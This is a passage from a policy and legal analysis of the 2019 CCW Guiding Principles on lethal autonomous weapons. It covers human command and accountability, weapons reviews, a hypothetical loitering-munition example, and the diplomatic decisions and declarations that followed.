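Principle (d) returns to the word "must". States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using any emerging weapons system, in part by operating it within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Here "control" is part of the military term "command and control", the arrangement by which commanders direct their forces. It covers who may give orders to whom, how the orders travel and who answers for the result. A weapon operates within the chain if the unit that fires it is acting under orders, even if commanders cannot redirect the weapon once it is in flight.

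The records of the talks support this interpretation. In paragraph 23 of the 2018 report, the group put the chain of command and human intervention in the operation of a weapon in separate sub-paragraphs, and qualified only intervention with "to the extent possible or feasible". The chair's summary for 2019 records that many existing weapons do not allow real-time supervision, and that delegations "nevertheless" insisted on a responsible chain of human command and control. The delegations evidently thought that a weapon could be under such a chain of command without being supervised in real time.

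"Responsible" has a history in the law of war too. Under the 1949 Geneva Conventions, one condition for members of a militia to qualify as prisoners of war is that they be commanded by a person responsible for subordinates. *Command Responsibility in an Era of New Weapons*, a post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, cites the lawyer Yoram Dinstein's view that a commander's liability for subordinates follows from this requirement. The requirement, which separates an organised force from an armed crowd, concerns relations between people and predates the question of what a weapon may do on its own.

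According to the chair's summary for 2018, some delegations called for a "double principle of command and subordination", under which people would define and adjust the weapon's mission and make the concrete decisions on when and where to use force. The weapon would also have to maintain communication links, even if intermittent, with the chain of command. This would have brought command close to control over an attack, but the group did not include it in the principle. The group did put "human" before "command and control", a word that the matching sub-paragraph of paragraph 23 lacks. This made it harder to argue that a computer could be part of the chain of command.

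### Comparison with a rule of human control

A study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2021) of autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law examines who must respect the law's provisions, what those provisions contain, and when and where they apply. Similar questions show how the Guiding Principles differ from a rule of human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots proposes such a rule in detail in its *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020), which outlines a treaty with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, prohibitions on some weapons, and duties that apply to the use of the rest.

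| Question | Principles (b), (c) and (d) | The Campaign's proposed treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | States by implication; no person or office in particular | States, which would have to make sure that operators meet certain conditions |
| When must they meet it? | At the decision on use under (b); at unspecified stages under (c); in development, deployment and use under (d) | Whenever a weapon applies force |
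| Does it set a minimum? | A responsible human, and compliance with existing law | Meaningful control, with the required elements still to be chosen |
| Would any weapon fail? | Only one that existing law already forbids, or for whose use no human is responsible | Yes, including weapons too complex for users to understand and weapons that target people |

The difference over who owes the duty comes partly from drafting. A sentence such as "human control must be retained" would also omit the responsible person, as (b) does. The Campaign's version is clearer because it outlines a treaty, which creates obligations for the states that join it.

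The difference is more substantial on timing. Supporters of human control accepted that some of it could take place before or after an attack. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* asks for mechanisms before, during and after use, but also says that people must control attacks at the most basic tactical level of fighting, not only a whole operation or strategy. Careful design can help people exercise that control but cannot replace it. Principle (c) allows interaction at various stages without specifying whether good work at one stage can excuse its absence at another.

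The Campaign's minimum was less definite than it sounded. It listed the operator's understanding of the weapon, time for deliberation, predictability, the ability to intervene, and limits on time, area and targets. It wrote that none of these would be sufficient alone, and that further analysis would have to show which of them a treaty should require. The Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute for humanitarian and human rights law, proposed a much stricter standard of "active and constant" human control over every individual attack, by which it meant continuous or at least frequent and periodic control. An agreement on the words "human control" would therefore have left a large dispute about how much control to require.

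The most important practical question is whether the principles would rule out any weapon. According to ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a human always decides to launch an autonomous weapon and carry out the attack, even if people speak loosely of the machine "deciding". If a human decision to launch is enough to satisfy principle (b), every autonomous weapon complies. Principle (c) excludes whatever IHL excludes. Principle (d) concerns the organisation around the weapon, so an army can comply without changing the weapon. The Campaign, by contrast, would ban weapons that select and engage people, even under meaningful human control, on grounds of human dignity. The 2019 principles contain no prohibitions, unlike the 2026 draft GGE report on which ICRC (2026) comments.

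### One loitering weapon, two releases

A hypothetical loitering weapon illustrates these differences. A loitering weapon is a small aircraft that circles until its sensor detects a target and then dives onto it. This one searches for vehicles carrying air-defence radars. It has a single warhead and destroys itself if its time runs out. After launch nobody can recall it or see what its sensor detects. It has passed a weapons review, and a trained officer launches it on orders.

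In one operation, the officer confines the weapon to one square kilometre for ten minutes. In another, the officer releases the same weapon over a thousand square kilometres for three days, assuming it can stay in the air that long. The area is 1,000 times as large and the time is 432 times as long, so multiplying the two gives the second release 432,000 times as much area and time in which something unexpected could happen.

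The risk of a mistaken strike does not grow by that factor, because the weapon cannot look everywhere at once. Suppose it inspects one civilian vehicle a minute, has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking each one for a radar vehicle, and finds no real radar. In ten minutes it inspects ten vehicles, and the chance of a mistaken strike is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰, or about 0.1%. In three days, with the same error rate per vehicle, it inspects 4,320 vehicles, and the chance is 1 − 0.9999⁴³²⁰, or about 35%.

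The officer also knows less about the larger area. Someone can observe one square kilometre shortly before launch, so the information will be at most a little over ten minutes old when the weapon strikes. Nobody can know a thousand square kilometres of inhabited land that well, and by the third day a ceasefire may have begun or a radar vehicle may have parked beside a hospital.

| Standard | One square kilometre, ten minutes | A thousand square kilometres, three days |
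|---|---|---|
| Principle (b) | Met, because a human decided on the launch | Met, for the same reason |
| Principle (c) | Probably met, if the officer has checked the area | Depends on what IHL requires |
| Principle (d) | Met, if the unit has a responsible chain of command | Met, on the same condition |
| Human control over individual attacks (Article 36) | Probably met | Probably not met without a way to intervene |
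| Meaningful human control (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots) | Probably met | Not met if the treaty limits area or time tightly |
| Active and constant control (Geneva Academy) | Probably not met, since nobody can act after launch | Not met |

The Article 36 row follows from a paper that Moyes also prepared, for the 2016 meeting of experts. Article 36 (2016) argues that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer operation make the outcome less predictable and so reduce human control. A system that operates for a long time may need some capacity for timely intervention. The paper gives no maximum area or duration, and it warns that environments differ. A commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a smaller area of land. A rule that set only fixed limits on area and duration could therefore be too strict at sea and too lax in a city.

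If the officer could abort the strike over a radio link, the three-day release would come closer to meeting all three standards of human control. The entries for (b) and (d) would not change, because the link would not affect who decided to launch or the chain of command.

Everything in the row for (c) depends on IHL. In the ICRC's view, existing law already separates the two operations. Since nobody intervenes after activation, users must assess, when they activate the weapon, every strike possible across the whole area and period, allowing for foreseeable changes. They can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. The choice of target helps the officer, because a military radar is a military objective by its nature, whereas a requisitioned lorry is one only while soldiers are using it. The ICRC uses loitering weapons against radars as an example. If they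 are part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, the attacker may judge each strike's military advantage in light of the whole attack, but that attack must still be finite and have defined limits. On this account, three days over an inhabited district would be very hard to justify, and the ten-minute flight much easier.

The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) applies many of the same considerations. It says that an estimate of civilian harm should draw on all available information about civilians in the area while the weapon is operating, and about how well the weapon recognises its targets. An American officer would therefore also have reason to find the longer release more troubling. But the commentary sets no general limit on area or time, so the officer could go ahead if the expected harm was not excessive and the precautions were adequate.

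Both readings of IHL make area and duration relevant, which gives principle (c) some practical content. They differ on whether a long search can create so much uncertainty that no commander can make the required assessment. Article 36 frames the problem around the legal term "attack". If a commander may treat three days of searching as one attack, a single judgement at the start covers all of it. As weapons become able to search for longer, an "attack" may stretch until the commander is judging a campaign rather than a particular objective. The ICRC resists this by treating each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, but it acknowledges that views diverge.

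### Accountable on paper, but not reasonably responsible

Moyes calls (c) a "useful addition, but only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". It is useful because it connects human-machine interaction to legal compliance and recognises that both the technology and its surroundings affect how much interaction is necessary. It is a placeholder because it gives little guidance on what the interaction should consist of. The word is not necessarily a criticism, since Article 36 has also used it for its own term, "meaningful human control". The NGO wanted states to define that term by agreeing on the elements of control. Principle (c) also left the details for states to work out, but did not commit them to including control.

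The commentary's more serious criticism is that (d) does not prevent an institution from authorising a weapon to operate with too much freedom. The commander would then be accountable under the chain of command but "not reasonably responsible" for what the weapon did. Moyes does welcome the implication in (d) that gaps in accountability come from how people organise and manage weapons rather than from the technology itself.

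The three-day release is a case of this kind. Suppose that the officer follows doctrine, has a valid order and does not know the error rate, and that on the second day the weapon hits a civilian lorry. An inquiry can identify the officer at once, because the chain of command is intact. But it must then either punish someone who could not have foreseen that strike or look further up, where a planner relied on the testers and the testers never expected a three-day search. Moyes fears that armed forces will gradually get used to such arrangements, and that responsibility and accountability will be spread so widely that no one really bears either. The commentary describes British and Australian papers on systems of control as moves in this direction.

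Other writers hold that existing law and command structures close the gap. *Accountability*, a chapter in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, rejects the idea that autonomy would create an "accountability gap" and deprive the law of its force. The United States says that, under existing arrangements, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, whatever weapon they use. It also says that designers, developers, procurement officials, commanders and operators are each responsible for their own decisions under IHL, and that using a machine does not excuse them. In its account, militaries put this responsibility into practice through the chain of command, discipline, incident reports and investigations, while testing and training teach commanders what effects to expect.

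Technology may make the investigations easier. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a paper from a US Defense Department institute, argues that decisions people make under stress have always been hard to reconstruct, whereas a computer can record the information it considered and the options it rejected. Such a record provides evidence for holding the commander to account and does not absolve him or her. In the example, a log might show that the lorry looked like a radar vehicle to the sensor. The log would be more useful for showing who had known about that weakness than for showing that the officer should have known.

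Establishing what the officer should have known is difficult. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for violations that they knew or should have known about and failed to stop. The Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* points out that the "should have known" standard depends on reasonable foreseeability, which is unclear for weapons that use artificial intelligence. The doctrine was also designed for the acts of subordinates, and a weapon is not a subordinate. An officer who cannot recall the weapon cannot stop a violation after launch, so any case would have to focus on the decision to launch.

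One answer is that the wrongful act is launching a weapon one does not understand. HCSS (2025), a paper from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, argues that politicians and commanders who deployed a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are morally responsible for the harm. This leaves no gap in moral responsibility, even if there is a legal one. The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion about the law. It holds that if users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects in the circumstances, using it is like firing blind and violates the ban on indiscriminate attacks. If states accepted this, an investigator would only have to show that the officer launched a three-day search without a sound basis for judging its effects, not that the officer could foresee the particular lorry.

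This is a better reply to Moyes than pointing to the chain of command, because it connects accountability to what the commander could know. But it does so by bringing back much of what supporters of human control had asked for, namely that users understand the weapon and limit where and for how long it operates. The United States does not go as far. It holds that decisions should be judged on the information available at the time, and that unintended civilian harm from accidents or malfunctions does not in itself violate IHL. Both positions are reasonable for ordinary weapons, but in the example they could protect an officer whom nobody had told about the 35% risk. State responsibility would not necessarily help, since it requires an internationally wrongful act.

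Existing law can therefore hold someone accountable in most cases, especially where that person knew of the danger. As Moyes pointed out, it is less certain that this person had real influence over the outcome. In 2019 the chair recorded "divergent views" among states on whether autonomy could lead to an accountability gap. Three years later, SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* found that nobody disputed the need for human responsibility, but that the policy debate had paid little attention to how anyone would be held responsible in practice. *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) recommended that states writing new rules on these weapons look at how international law already assigns responsibility for violations.

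### Did principle (c) exclude human control?

Principle (c) was open to two readings from its adoption. Acheson saw the 2019 outcome as a few powerful states excluding human control. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, writing for SIPRI, thought the principle reflected the growing focus on human control over the years. They knew about the objections, since in the same chapter they attribute the removal of the phrase "human control" to American insistence.

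The SIPRI reading convincingly explains why the principle exists. Without years of argument about human control, the group would have had little reason to add a principle on human-machine interaction to the ten it already had. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also wrote in its 2020 commentary that the new principle reflected strong interest in retaining human control, though it adopted Article 36's description of the text as a placeholder.

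The exclusion reading is the stronger interpretation of what the principle requires. Several states fought to include the words "human control", but the group adopted different words with a wider meaning, so a state cannot plausibly claim that everyone agreed to human control under another name. The long debate could explain why (c) mentions the "quality and extent" of interaction, but it does not create a duty or establish how much interaction is required, which the drafters left unspecified.

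The exclusion was not complete, however, because principle (c) does not rule out a need for human control, and control is one of the "various forms" that interaction can take. A government can argue that a person must be able to intervene to ensure that a particular weapon, used in a particular setting, complies with IHL. That argument would be strong for the three-day release over inhabited land. But the government would have to base it on IHL and make it separately for each weapon, against states that interpret the same law differently. An agreed rule of human control would have given it a common starting point.

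## The other eight principles and the legal status of the text

The remaining eight principles add little to existing law. Principles (a) and (e) restate obligations states already had. Under (f), (g) and (h), states should consider or assess certain matters, while (i), (j) and (k) concern how the CCW should handle the subject. In its November 2019 commentary, Article 36 thought that perhaps only (g) opened any "productive space". Still, a group that disagreed about most of the subject accepted all eight principles, and some of these principles settled points that could have taken up time in later talks.

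### Principle (a): humanitarian law, but not human rights law

Under principle (a), IHL "continues to apply fully" to every weapons system, and this covers the "potential development and use" of LAWS. It addressed the worry that someone might claim a new kind of weapon fell outside rules written for older ones. "Continues" implies that this is existing law, and "potential" allowed states that thought such weapons did not yet exist to accept the sentence.

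Moyes of Article 36 replies that no state had made that claim, so the parties were defeating a "straw man". He is mostly right, but Gill recalls that China raised concerns about the reference to IHL in 2017, which suggests that the point was less settled than Moyes thought. A government can accept that the law applies and still resist putting it in an agreed text. Principle (a) therefore had some value as a safeguard, though it does not resolve whether IHL is clear enough about autonomous weapons.

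Moyes's more serious objection is that (a) does not mention that IHL applies only in armed conflict. In peacetime, police and border guards come under international human rights law, which generally allows them to kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. If a government installs an armed robot on a border where there is no war, IHL does not govern its use, and people who cross illegally are not combatants. Principle (a) sounds comprehensive because it affirms that IHL applies to all weapons, but in Moyes's view the parties narrowed the debate by leaving out this limit.

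None of the eleven principles mentions human rights law, but a state that considers it relevant can rely on broader terms, such as "applicable international law" in (c) and (d) or "other applicable international legal obligations" in (h). However, (d) covers only weapons "in the framework of the CCW". Moyes thinks this limit makes human rights law seem less relevant, because the Convention is mainly about hostilities in armed conflict.

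The Convention's scope is also the best defence of the omission. In 2001 the parties amended it to cover civil wars but expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. A CCW text on policing would have gone beyond that scope. Still, the omission did not mean that states agreed human rights law was irrelevant. The chair's 2019 summary, published by the United Nations, records "a range of views" on the question. In October 2019 the European Union told the UN General Assembly that people must control lethal weapons to ensure compliance with both IHL and human rights law, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019). Argentina also mentioned both.

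### Principle (e): weapons reviews

Under principle (e), when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, "determination must be made" whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The wording follows Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which already binds the protocol's parties. The United States, India, Israel and Pakistan had not joined the protocol, but they could accept (e) because it begins "In accordance with States' obligations under international law", so each state need do only what its own obligations require.

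The NGO Article 36 notes that this opening also avoids suggesting that the full duty is customary law, which would also bind states outside the protocol. It concludes that (e) "does not add anything of value". The French text in the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019), the report of the November meeting, is weaker still, using "il convient", roughly "it is appropriate", where the English original has "must".

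The practical argument for principle (e) is that a review can stop an unlawful weapon before anyone uses it. Many states in the GGE considered reviews valuable, whatever they thought of a treaty. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the European Union and the Netherlands wanted states to be more open about their reviews and to share good practice. Another proposal was an annual review mechanism through the CCW. Principle (e) gave these ideas a basis in agreed text but did not adopt any of them.

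It also leaves open how to review a weapon that uses artificial intelligence. Dörmann of the ICRC gave the GGE four difficulties in August 2018, according to the United Nations report of that year's session:

- deciding which new or modified systems need a review
- choosing the criteria, which might include ethics as well as treaty law
- assembling enough expertise
- dealing with uncertainty about how the weapon will behave

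Delegations had asked in April whether a state would have to review a self-learning weapon every time it changed itself. In 2019 the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, said that functions based on machine learning are also hard to review as separate components. States publish few reviews, so outsiders can rarely judge the results. Some delegations feared that international checks on reviews would interfere in national affairs.

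Principle (e) is also narrower than another passage in the 2018 report, where the group wrote that states must review any modification that significantly changes the use of an existing weapon. Principle (e) mentions only new weapons. Suppose an army buys a loitering weapon that recognises radar vehicles and later installs software that also recognises lorries. The aircraft and warhead are the same, but the weapon can now attack a type of vehicle that is often civilian. The passage on modifications would cover this update, but principle (e) would cover it only if the army regarded the updated weapon as new.

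Digital Watch reports that one speaker at the March 2019 session called reviews necessary but not enough, because commanders would find it increasingly difficult to understand these systems and judge whether using them was lawful in a specific context. This difficulty limits how far principle (e) can make up for the lack of a rule on human control.

### Principles (f) and (g): security and risk

Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire weapons based on these technologies should consider physical security, protection against hacking and "data spoofing", and the risks of proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. Spoofing means feeding a system false data, for example to make a bus look like a military vehicle to the weapon's sensor. Delegations had raised most of these dangers in 2018, and Libya told the General Assembly in October 2019 that illegal groups might obtain the technology.

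Moyes objects that (f) could apply to any weapon, and calls the reference to terrorist groups "a retrograde step". He argues that all parties to a conflict can commit crimes of terror, so the CCW should not bring this political label into a legal text. He is largely right that the principle is general, but spoofing is a particular danger for a weapon that acts on sensor data without a person to notice the mistake. The French version refers to data theft ("vol de données") instead of spoofing, so it loses this point. Principle (f) also omits exports, an obvious route to proliferation, because it applies only when states develop or acquire weapons.

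Principle (g) makes risk assessment and mitigation part of the design, development, testing and deployment of emerging technologies in any weapon. It has no explicit link to a treaty, so it applies equally to states that have not joined Additional Protocol I. Moyes values its loose wording, which could allow an assessment to go beyond legality and the harm from a single attack to cover unpredictable behaviour and harm that builds up over many uses.

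The loitering weapon from the earlier example shows why cumulative harm matters. Each ten-minute release carried about a 0.1% chance of a mistaken strike and might be lawful. But over a thousand releases, at ten civilian vehicles each, the weapon would inspect about 10,000 vehicles, and the chance of at least one mistaken strike would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. IHL mainly applies to each attack separately, whereas a risk assessment can cover the whole series before an army adopts the weapon.

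But principle (g) does not set an acceptable level of risk or require a state to abandon a weapon whose risk is too high. Moyes himself thought the principle was promising for weapons policy in general, not specifically for autonomy.

### Principle (h): using the technology to uphold the law

Under principle (h), "consideration should be given" to using these technologies in upholding compliance with IHL and other legal obligations. This wording was the 2018 compromise over the weapons' possible benefits. The United States was the main sponsor of the idea, but Russia also argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons could improve the implementation of IHL, for instance by being more precise.

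In April 2018, Viacheslav Pshikhopov, a Russian roboticist, had asked the GGE whether it was better to let a human operator make a wrong decision that kills people, or to use "smart" autonomous weapons with far fewer casualties. He said that human error caused ten per cent of total losses in unmanned systems, but that figure concerns lost machines, not civilians, so it does not support the comparison. His other example, an American system that identified moving objects with fewer errors than people did, was more relevant.

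Brazil, Chile and Pakistan thought autonomous weapons were more likely to undermine IHL. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, most states seriously doubted that the weapons would perform as expected in complex environments. In 2019, several delegations took the intermediate position that autonomous systems could complement human decisions about IHL but never replace them.

Moyes accepts a limited version of the American argument, that some new weapons may pose less risk to civilians than those armed forces already use. But principle (h) contains no such comparison, so it presents weapons as a way of protecting civilians when, at most, some could be shown to endanger them less.

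Moyes's legal objection is that principle (h) reverses the proper order by treating technology as a means of complying with the law, when states must comply with the law in how they use technology. He argues that people can always comply, if necessary by calling off an attack. He adds that the word "upholding" allows governments to avoid admitting that their forces have a problem for the technology to solve.

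A more accurate weapon can make more precautions feasible, though Moyes is right that no army needs an autonomous weapon to obey the law. A commander who has only unguided artillery may be unable to lawfully attack a missile launcher next to a block of flats, but might be able to do so with a more precise weapon. Greater precision helps the attacker as well as the civilians, which may be why campaigners distrust the argument.

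A better criticism of (h) is that it is one-sided. There is no matching principle that states should consider whether the technology could make compliance harder. The opening paragraph mentions "potential challenges" to IHL, and (g) covers risks, but neither is as direct as (h).

The French version of (h) can be read differently. Under it, states should consider using the technology "dans le cadre du respect du droit international humanitaire" ("within the framework of respect for" IHL). This is close to the order Moyes wanted, because it makes the law a limit on using the technology. English was the original language, so the French wording is weak evidence of what the negotiators meant. In either language, a state can comply by considering the technology and then deciding against it.

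### Principles (i) and (j): human qualities and peaceful uses

Principle (i) is that states should not "anthropomorphize" these technologies when they draw up policy. If officials speak of a weapon that "decides" or "obeys the law", responsibility can seem to pass from people to the machine, a transfer that principle (b) rules out. Moyes admits that campaigners make this mistake too. They sometimes argue that a weapon cannot apply the proportionality rule, although that rule binds only people. He thinks (i) probably adds little but is a useful reminder.

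Principle (i) is difficult to apply because anthropomorphic language is common in the subject's vocabulary. The British definition describes LAWS as understanding "higher-level intent", and the next principle, (j), refers to "intelligent autonomous technologies". Principle (i) gives no guidance on which words to avoid. It also does not rule out a prohibition, since a ban on weapons that select people as targets would bind those who build and use them.

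Under principle (j), CCW discussions and policy measures "should not hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses" of autonomous technology. This wording reflects a fear that rules on weapons would hold back civilian technology. The fear has some basis, because the same sensors and software can serve both a civilian delivery vehicle and a weapon. Arms treaties often contain similar safeguards. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, protects the civilian chemical industry, so (j) would not be unusual in a future treaty.

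Moyes considers the fear of hampering progress exaggerated, because states are unlikely to ban computers and sensors by accident and the CCW's prohibition of blinding laser weapons did not affect civilian technology. He is puzzled that principle (j) extends even to "discussions", since he doubts that talks in Geneva could slow down research. He takes the word "access" more seriously, because governments may restrict a technology's export for political reasons if they classify it as useful for both civilian and military purposes. Principle (j) does not explain how to distinguish peaceful from military uses, and the parties did not define "intelligent autonomous technologies".

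### Principle (k): the CCW as "an appropriate framework"

In (k), the parties affirmed that the CCW offers "an appropriate framework" for the subject because it seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian considerations. In 2018 the group had also argued that the CCW was suitable because new protocols can extend it and many kinds of participants can take part. It called the CCW "an ideal platform" for reaching common understandings.

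The principle addressed a real possibility that the talks would move elsewhere. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned in 2019 that, without a negotiating mandate that year, it would be time to move to another forum, such as the General Assembly's First Committee on disarmament. The Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote, so no single state could have blocked one there.

Governments with very different aims supported the CCW. In October 2019 Australia and Estonia called it the most appropriate forum, and Finland called it "the only game in town", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Cuba considered it the ideal forum for negotiating a ban, and Guatemala thought it suitable for the same purpose. Treaty supporters had good reason to prefer the CCW because the major military powers took part in it, and a protocol that those powers accepted would do more than a treaty that they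 ignored.

Article 36 notes that the parties called the CCW "an" appropriate framework, not "the" appropriate framework, and that states can raise military and humanitarian considerations anywhere. Moyes considers it "a very different question" whether the CCW's way of working can produce a meaningful result. He finds it telling that the principles end with the forum endorsing itself, on "a flat note of insecurity".

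Principle (k) did not prevent states from taking the subject of autonomous weapons outside the CCW, as they had with the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities. Acheson reports that Israel, Russia and the United States argued that explosive weapons did not belong in the CCW. Austria and Ireland therefore took the subject elsewhere, and the first consultations on a political declaration were due on 18 November 2019, three days after the CCW meeting ended.

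The principle is also limited to the "objectives and purposes of the Convention". The Convention excludes internal disturbances, so (k) provides little support for treating the CCW as the right place to regulate autonomous weapons in policing.

### What the parties committed themselves to

In the opening paragraph, the parties affirmed that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the GGE's work. They affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a state that accepted principle (c) could later argue for a strict rule on human control or for no new rule at all.

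Article 36 therefore sees the principles as guidance for further work, not as its product. Moyes points out that (i) and (j) refer to "potential policy measures", which implies that the measures had yet to come. He also welcomes the mention of ethics and of "potential challenges" to IHL. The reference to challenges is useful to anyone who disputes that existing law already covers everything, because every party accepted that there might be a problem.

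The principles create no treaty obligation, which would have required a protocol or an amendment. States did not sign or ratify them, and no body checks whether states follow them. They are also weak evidence of how the parties interpret the CCW, although an agreed decision by a treaty's parties can sometimes serve that purpose. The parties expressly left the results of later discussions open, and most of the principles concern international law in general rather than the CCW's own provisions. The obligations behind (a) and (e) are binding independently of the principles.

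The wording is mostly cautious as well. Only (b), (d) and (e) contain "must". Principles (a) and (k) are statements of fact, and the other six use "should". Brehm (2019), in *Struggling for meaning at the CCW*, an article for the NGO Article 36, complains that the principles neither articulate core values nor "commit to certain behaviours". This is too harsh about values, since (b) clearly expresses the value that people, not machines, must answer for the use of weapons. Brehm is nearly right about behaviour, because the only definite act the principles require of states is the legal check in (e), which many states were already obliged to carry out.

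The principles have political weight. The final report lists 87 parties as taking part in the November meeting, and none of them blocked the text. States can quote it against a government that denies human responsibility for an attack, but it would be less useful against one that accepts responsibility and allows its weapons to search for targets for days.

### The decisions of November 2019

The annual meeting opened in Geneva on 13 November. Gjorgjinski, who had by then left his diplomatic post, presented the GGE's report in a video message. On 15 November the parties adopted their own final report by consensus, with the eleven principles as Annex III.

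The states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons "endorsed" the principles but only "took note" of the Group of Governmental Experts' report from which they came, including its conclusions. Taking note of a document means acknowledging it without approving it. The group's conclusion that human judgement is essential therefore has a lower status than the principles, although the group had agreed on both.

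A more difficult question was what the GGE should do next. The August session had left the parties to decide whether to add "development" to the "clarification" and "consideration" of aspects of a "normative and operational framework". Adding it would require the GGE to write at least part of a framework, when it could otherwise finish with a description of the problem. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) quotes an August draft as providing for the "clarification and development of normative and operational frameworks".

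Russia opposed the addition, arguing that the GGE could not change its own mandate and that the decision belonged to the 2021 Review Conference. Gjorgjinski and many states wanted the word. In his summary, issued five days before the meeting, he reported "strong momentum toward consensus" and strongly encouraged the parties to include it. *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020), the Campaign's account of the meeting, says that the vast majority of states that addressed the subject supported developing a framework. Russia and the United States still opposed any binding instrument or political measure.

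The parties accepted the word. For 2020 and 2021, the GGE was to adopt consensus recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development of aspects" of the framework.

How they persuaded Russia is unclear. They negotiated the final report in private, without interpretation and with NGOs excluded, which Acheson calls unprecedented. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2019) lists 17 Russian interventions in the public debate on the report on 15 November. The United Kingdom came next with six. The list does not give the subjects, and some of Russia's interventions may have been about other topics in the report, which also covered incendiary weapons and the Convention's finances.

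The compromise on meeting days may have helped. Almost every state wanted thirty days over the two years. Only Russia wanted twenty, citing the Convention's poor finances. The parties settled on ten days in 2020 and ten to twenty in 2021, with the exact number to be decided in 2020, so either side could still get the total it wanted. The GGE was to meet on 22–26 June and 10–14 August 2020 under Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, if the Convention's finances allowed.

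"Development" did not mean negotiating a treaty. LeGrone's *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW* reports that the parties could not agree to start a formal process towards a legal instrument. They also did not define the "normative and operational framework". Gjorgjinski, the chair, had proposed that the "normative" part set boundaries on acceptable autonomy in the critical functions, through prohibitions or exceptions, and that the "operational" part collect good practice for designing, deploying and using weapons within those boundaries. The proposal would have given the talks a clear structure, but the mandate does not include it.

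Critics disliked the vagueness. In its *Statement at Informal Consultations of the August 2019 CCW GGE on LAWS* (2019), ICRAC had already objected to a framework "of an unknown or unstated legal status" and asked that the goal be a legally binding instrument. Brehm wrote that the November mandate left room for initiatives "pointing in radically different directions". Finland expected an effective framework by 2021, but the United States had not agreed to anything that would require the framework to be binding.

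Under the mandate, the group was also to take the principles into account, together with its earlier conclusions and its work on legal, technological and military questions, when considering a framework that did not yet exist. It could "further develop and elaborate" the principles.

### The same text as a political declaration

France and Germany also used the principles in the Alliance for Multilateralism, which their foreign ministers, Jean-Yves Le Drian and Heiko Maas, launched at the General Assembly in September 2019. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *A new Alliance for Multilateralism* describes it as an informal network of countries that favour international cooperation. On 26 September, seven weeks before the endorsement, ministers at an Alliance meeting in New York signed a declaration on LAWS with the eleven principles attached.

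The number of signatories is uncertain. The German Federal Foreign Office reported that more than 50 foreign ministers attended the meeting, but not all of them necessarily signed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported "at least 16" co-signatories in October, although its other accounts refer to dozens of ministers. *New alliances for meaningful human control*, published later by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, mentions about 40 states in the Alliance that championed the principles.

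The declaration has only four paragraphs. In the Alliance for Multilateralism's text, the signatories encouraged states to promote the "worldwide application" of the principles and to work on expanding them. They also called for the "clarification and development" of an "effective and comprehensive" framework by the GGE. Ministers thus publicly endorsed the word that Russia was resisting in Geneva. The attached principles are almost identical to the GGE's and keep the clause "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

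The declaration that France and Germany originally proposed was stronger. According to the United Nations report of the 2018 session, it would have affirmed human control and included transparency and a review of the technology. The Alliance text contains none of these. Its own paragraphs do mention "control", but only in saying that the signatories wanted the production, use and transfer of future weapons to be "firmly grounded in International Law and state-control". State control means that governments are in charge of the weapons, which does not require a person to control an attack.

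Article 36 therefore called the declaration a "reframing" of existing text. The reframing allowed France and Germany to argue that they had kept their promise to work for a political declaration, although the content had not changed. This criticism is strong because signatories that belonged to the GGE had already agreed to every principle in August. The German Federal Foreign Office described the government's aim as a worldwide ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the declaration its minister signed contains no ban.

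Other campaigners feared that governments would treat the declaration as a substitute for a treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Only a new ban treaty will prevent a future of killer robots* (2019) urged the ministers to start negotiations immediately, and in October the Campaign dismissed "normative frameworks" and further principles as "diplomatic treading water". But its coordinator, Mary Wareham, called the declaration "yet another step down the path leading to the inevitable treaty" in Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots ban treaty only credible solution* (2019). Wareham and Kantack also noted that this was the first time so many high-level representatives had acknowledged the problem together.

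That attention from ministers was the declaration's main contribution, since the text did not strengthen the principles or settle what should follow them. Ireland, Italy and Switzerland still spoke in favour of a political declaration at the CCW meeting in November, which suggests they did not think the Alliance's declaration was the one they wanted.

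## How states interpreted the principles in 2020 and 2021

In 2020 the GGE's new chair, Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, asked governments to explain in writing how they would put the eleven principles into practice. More than thirty replied, alone or jointly. Most discussed human control, but they disagreed about whether new law was needed to complete the principles. They had not resolved this by the end of the GGE's mandate, and the group finished its work in December 2021 without a substantive report.

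### The request for commentaries

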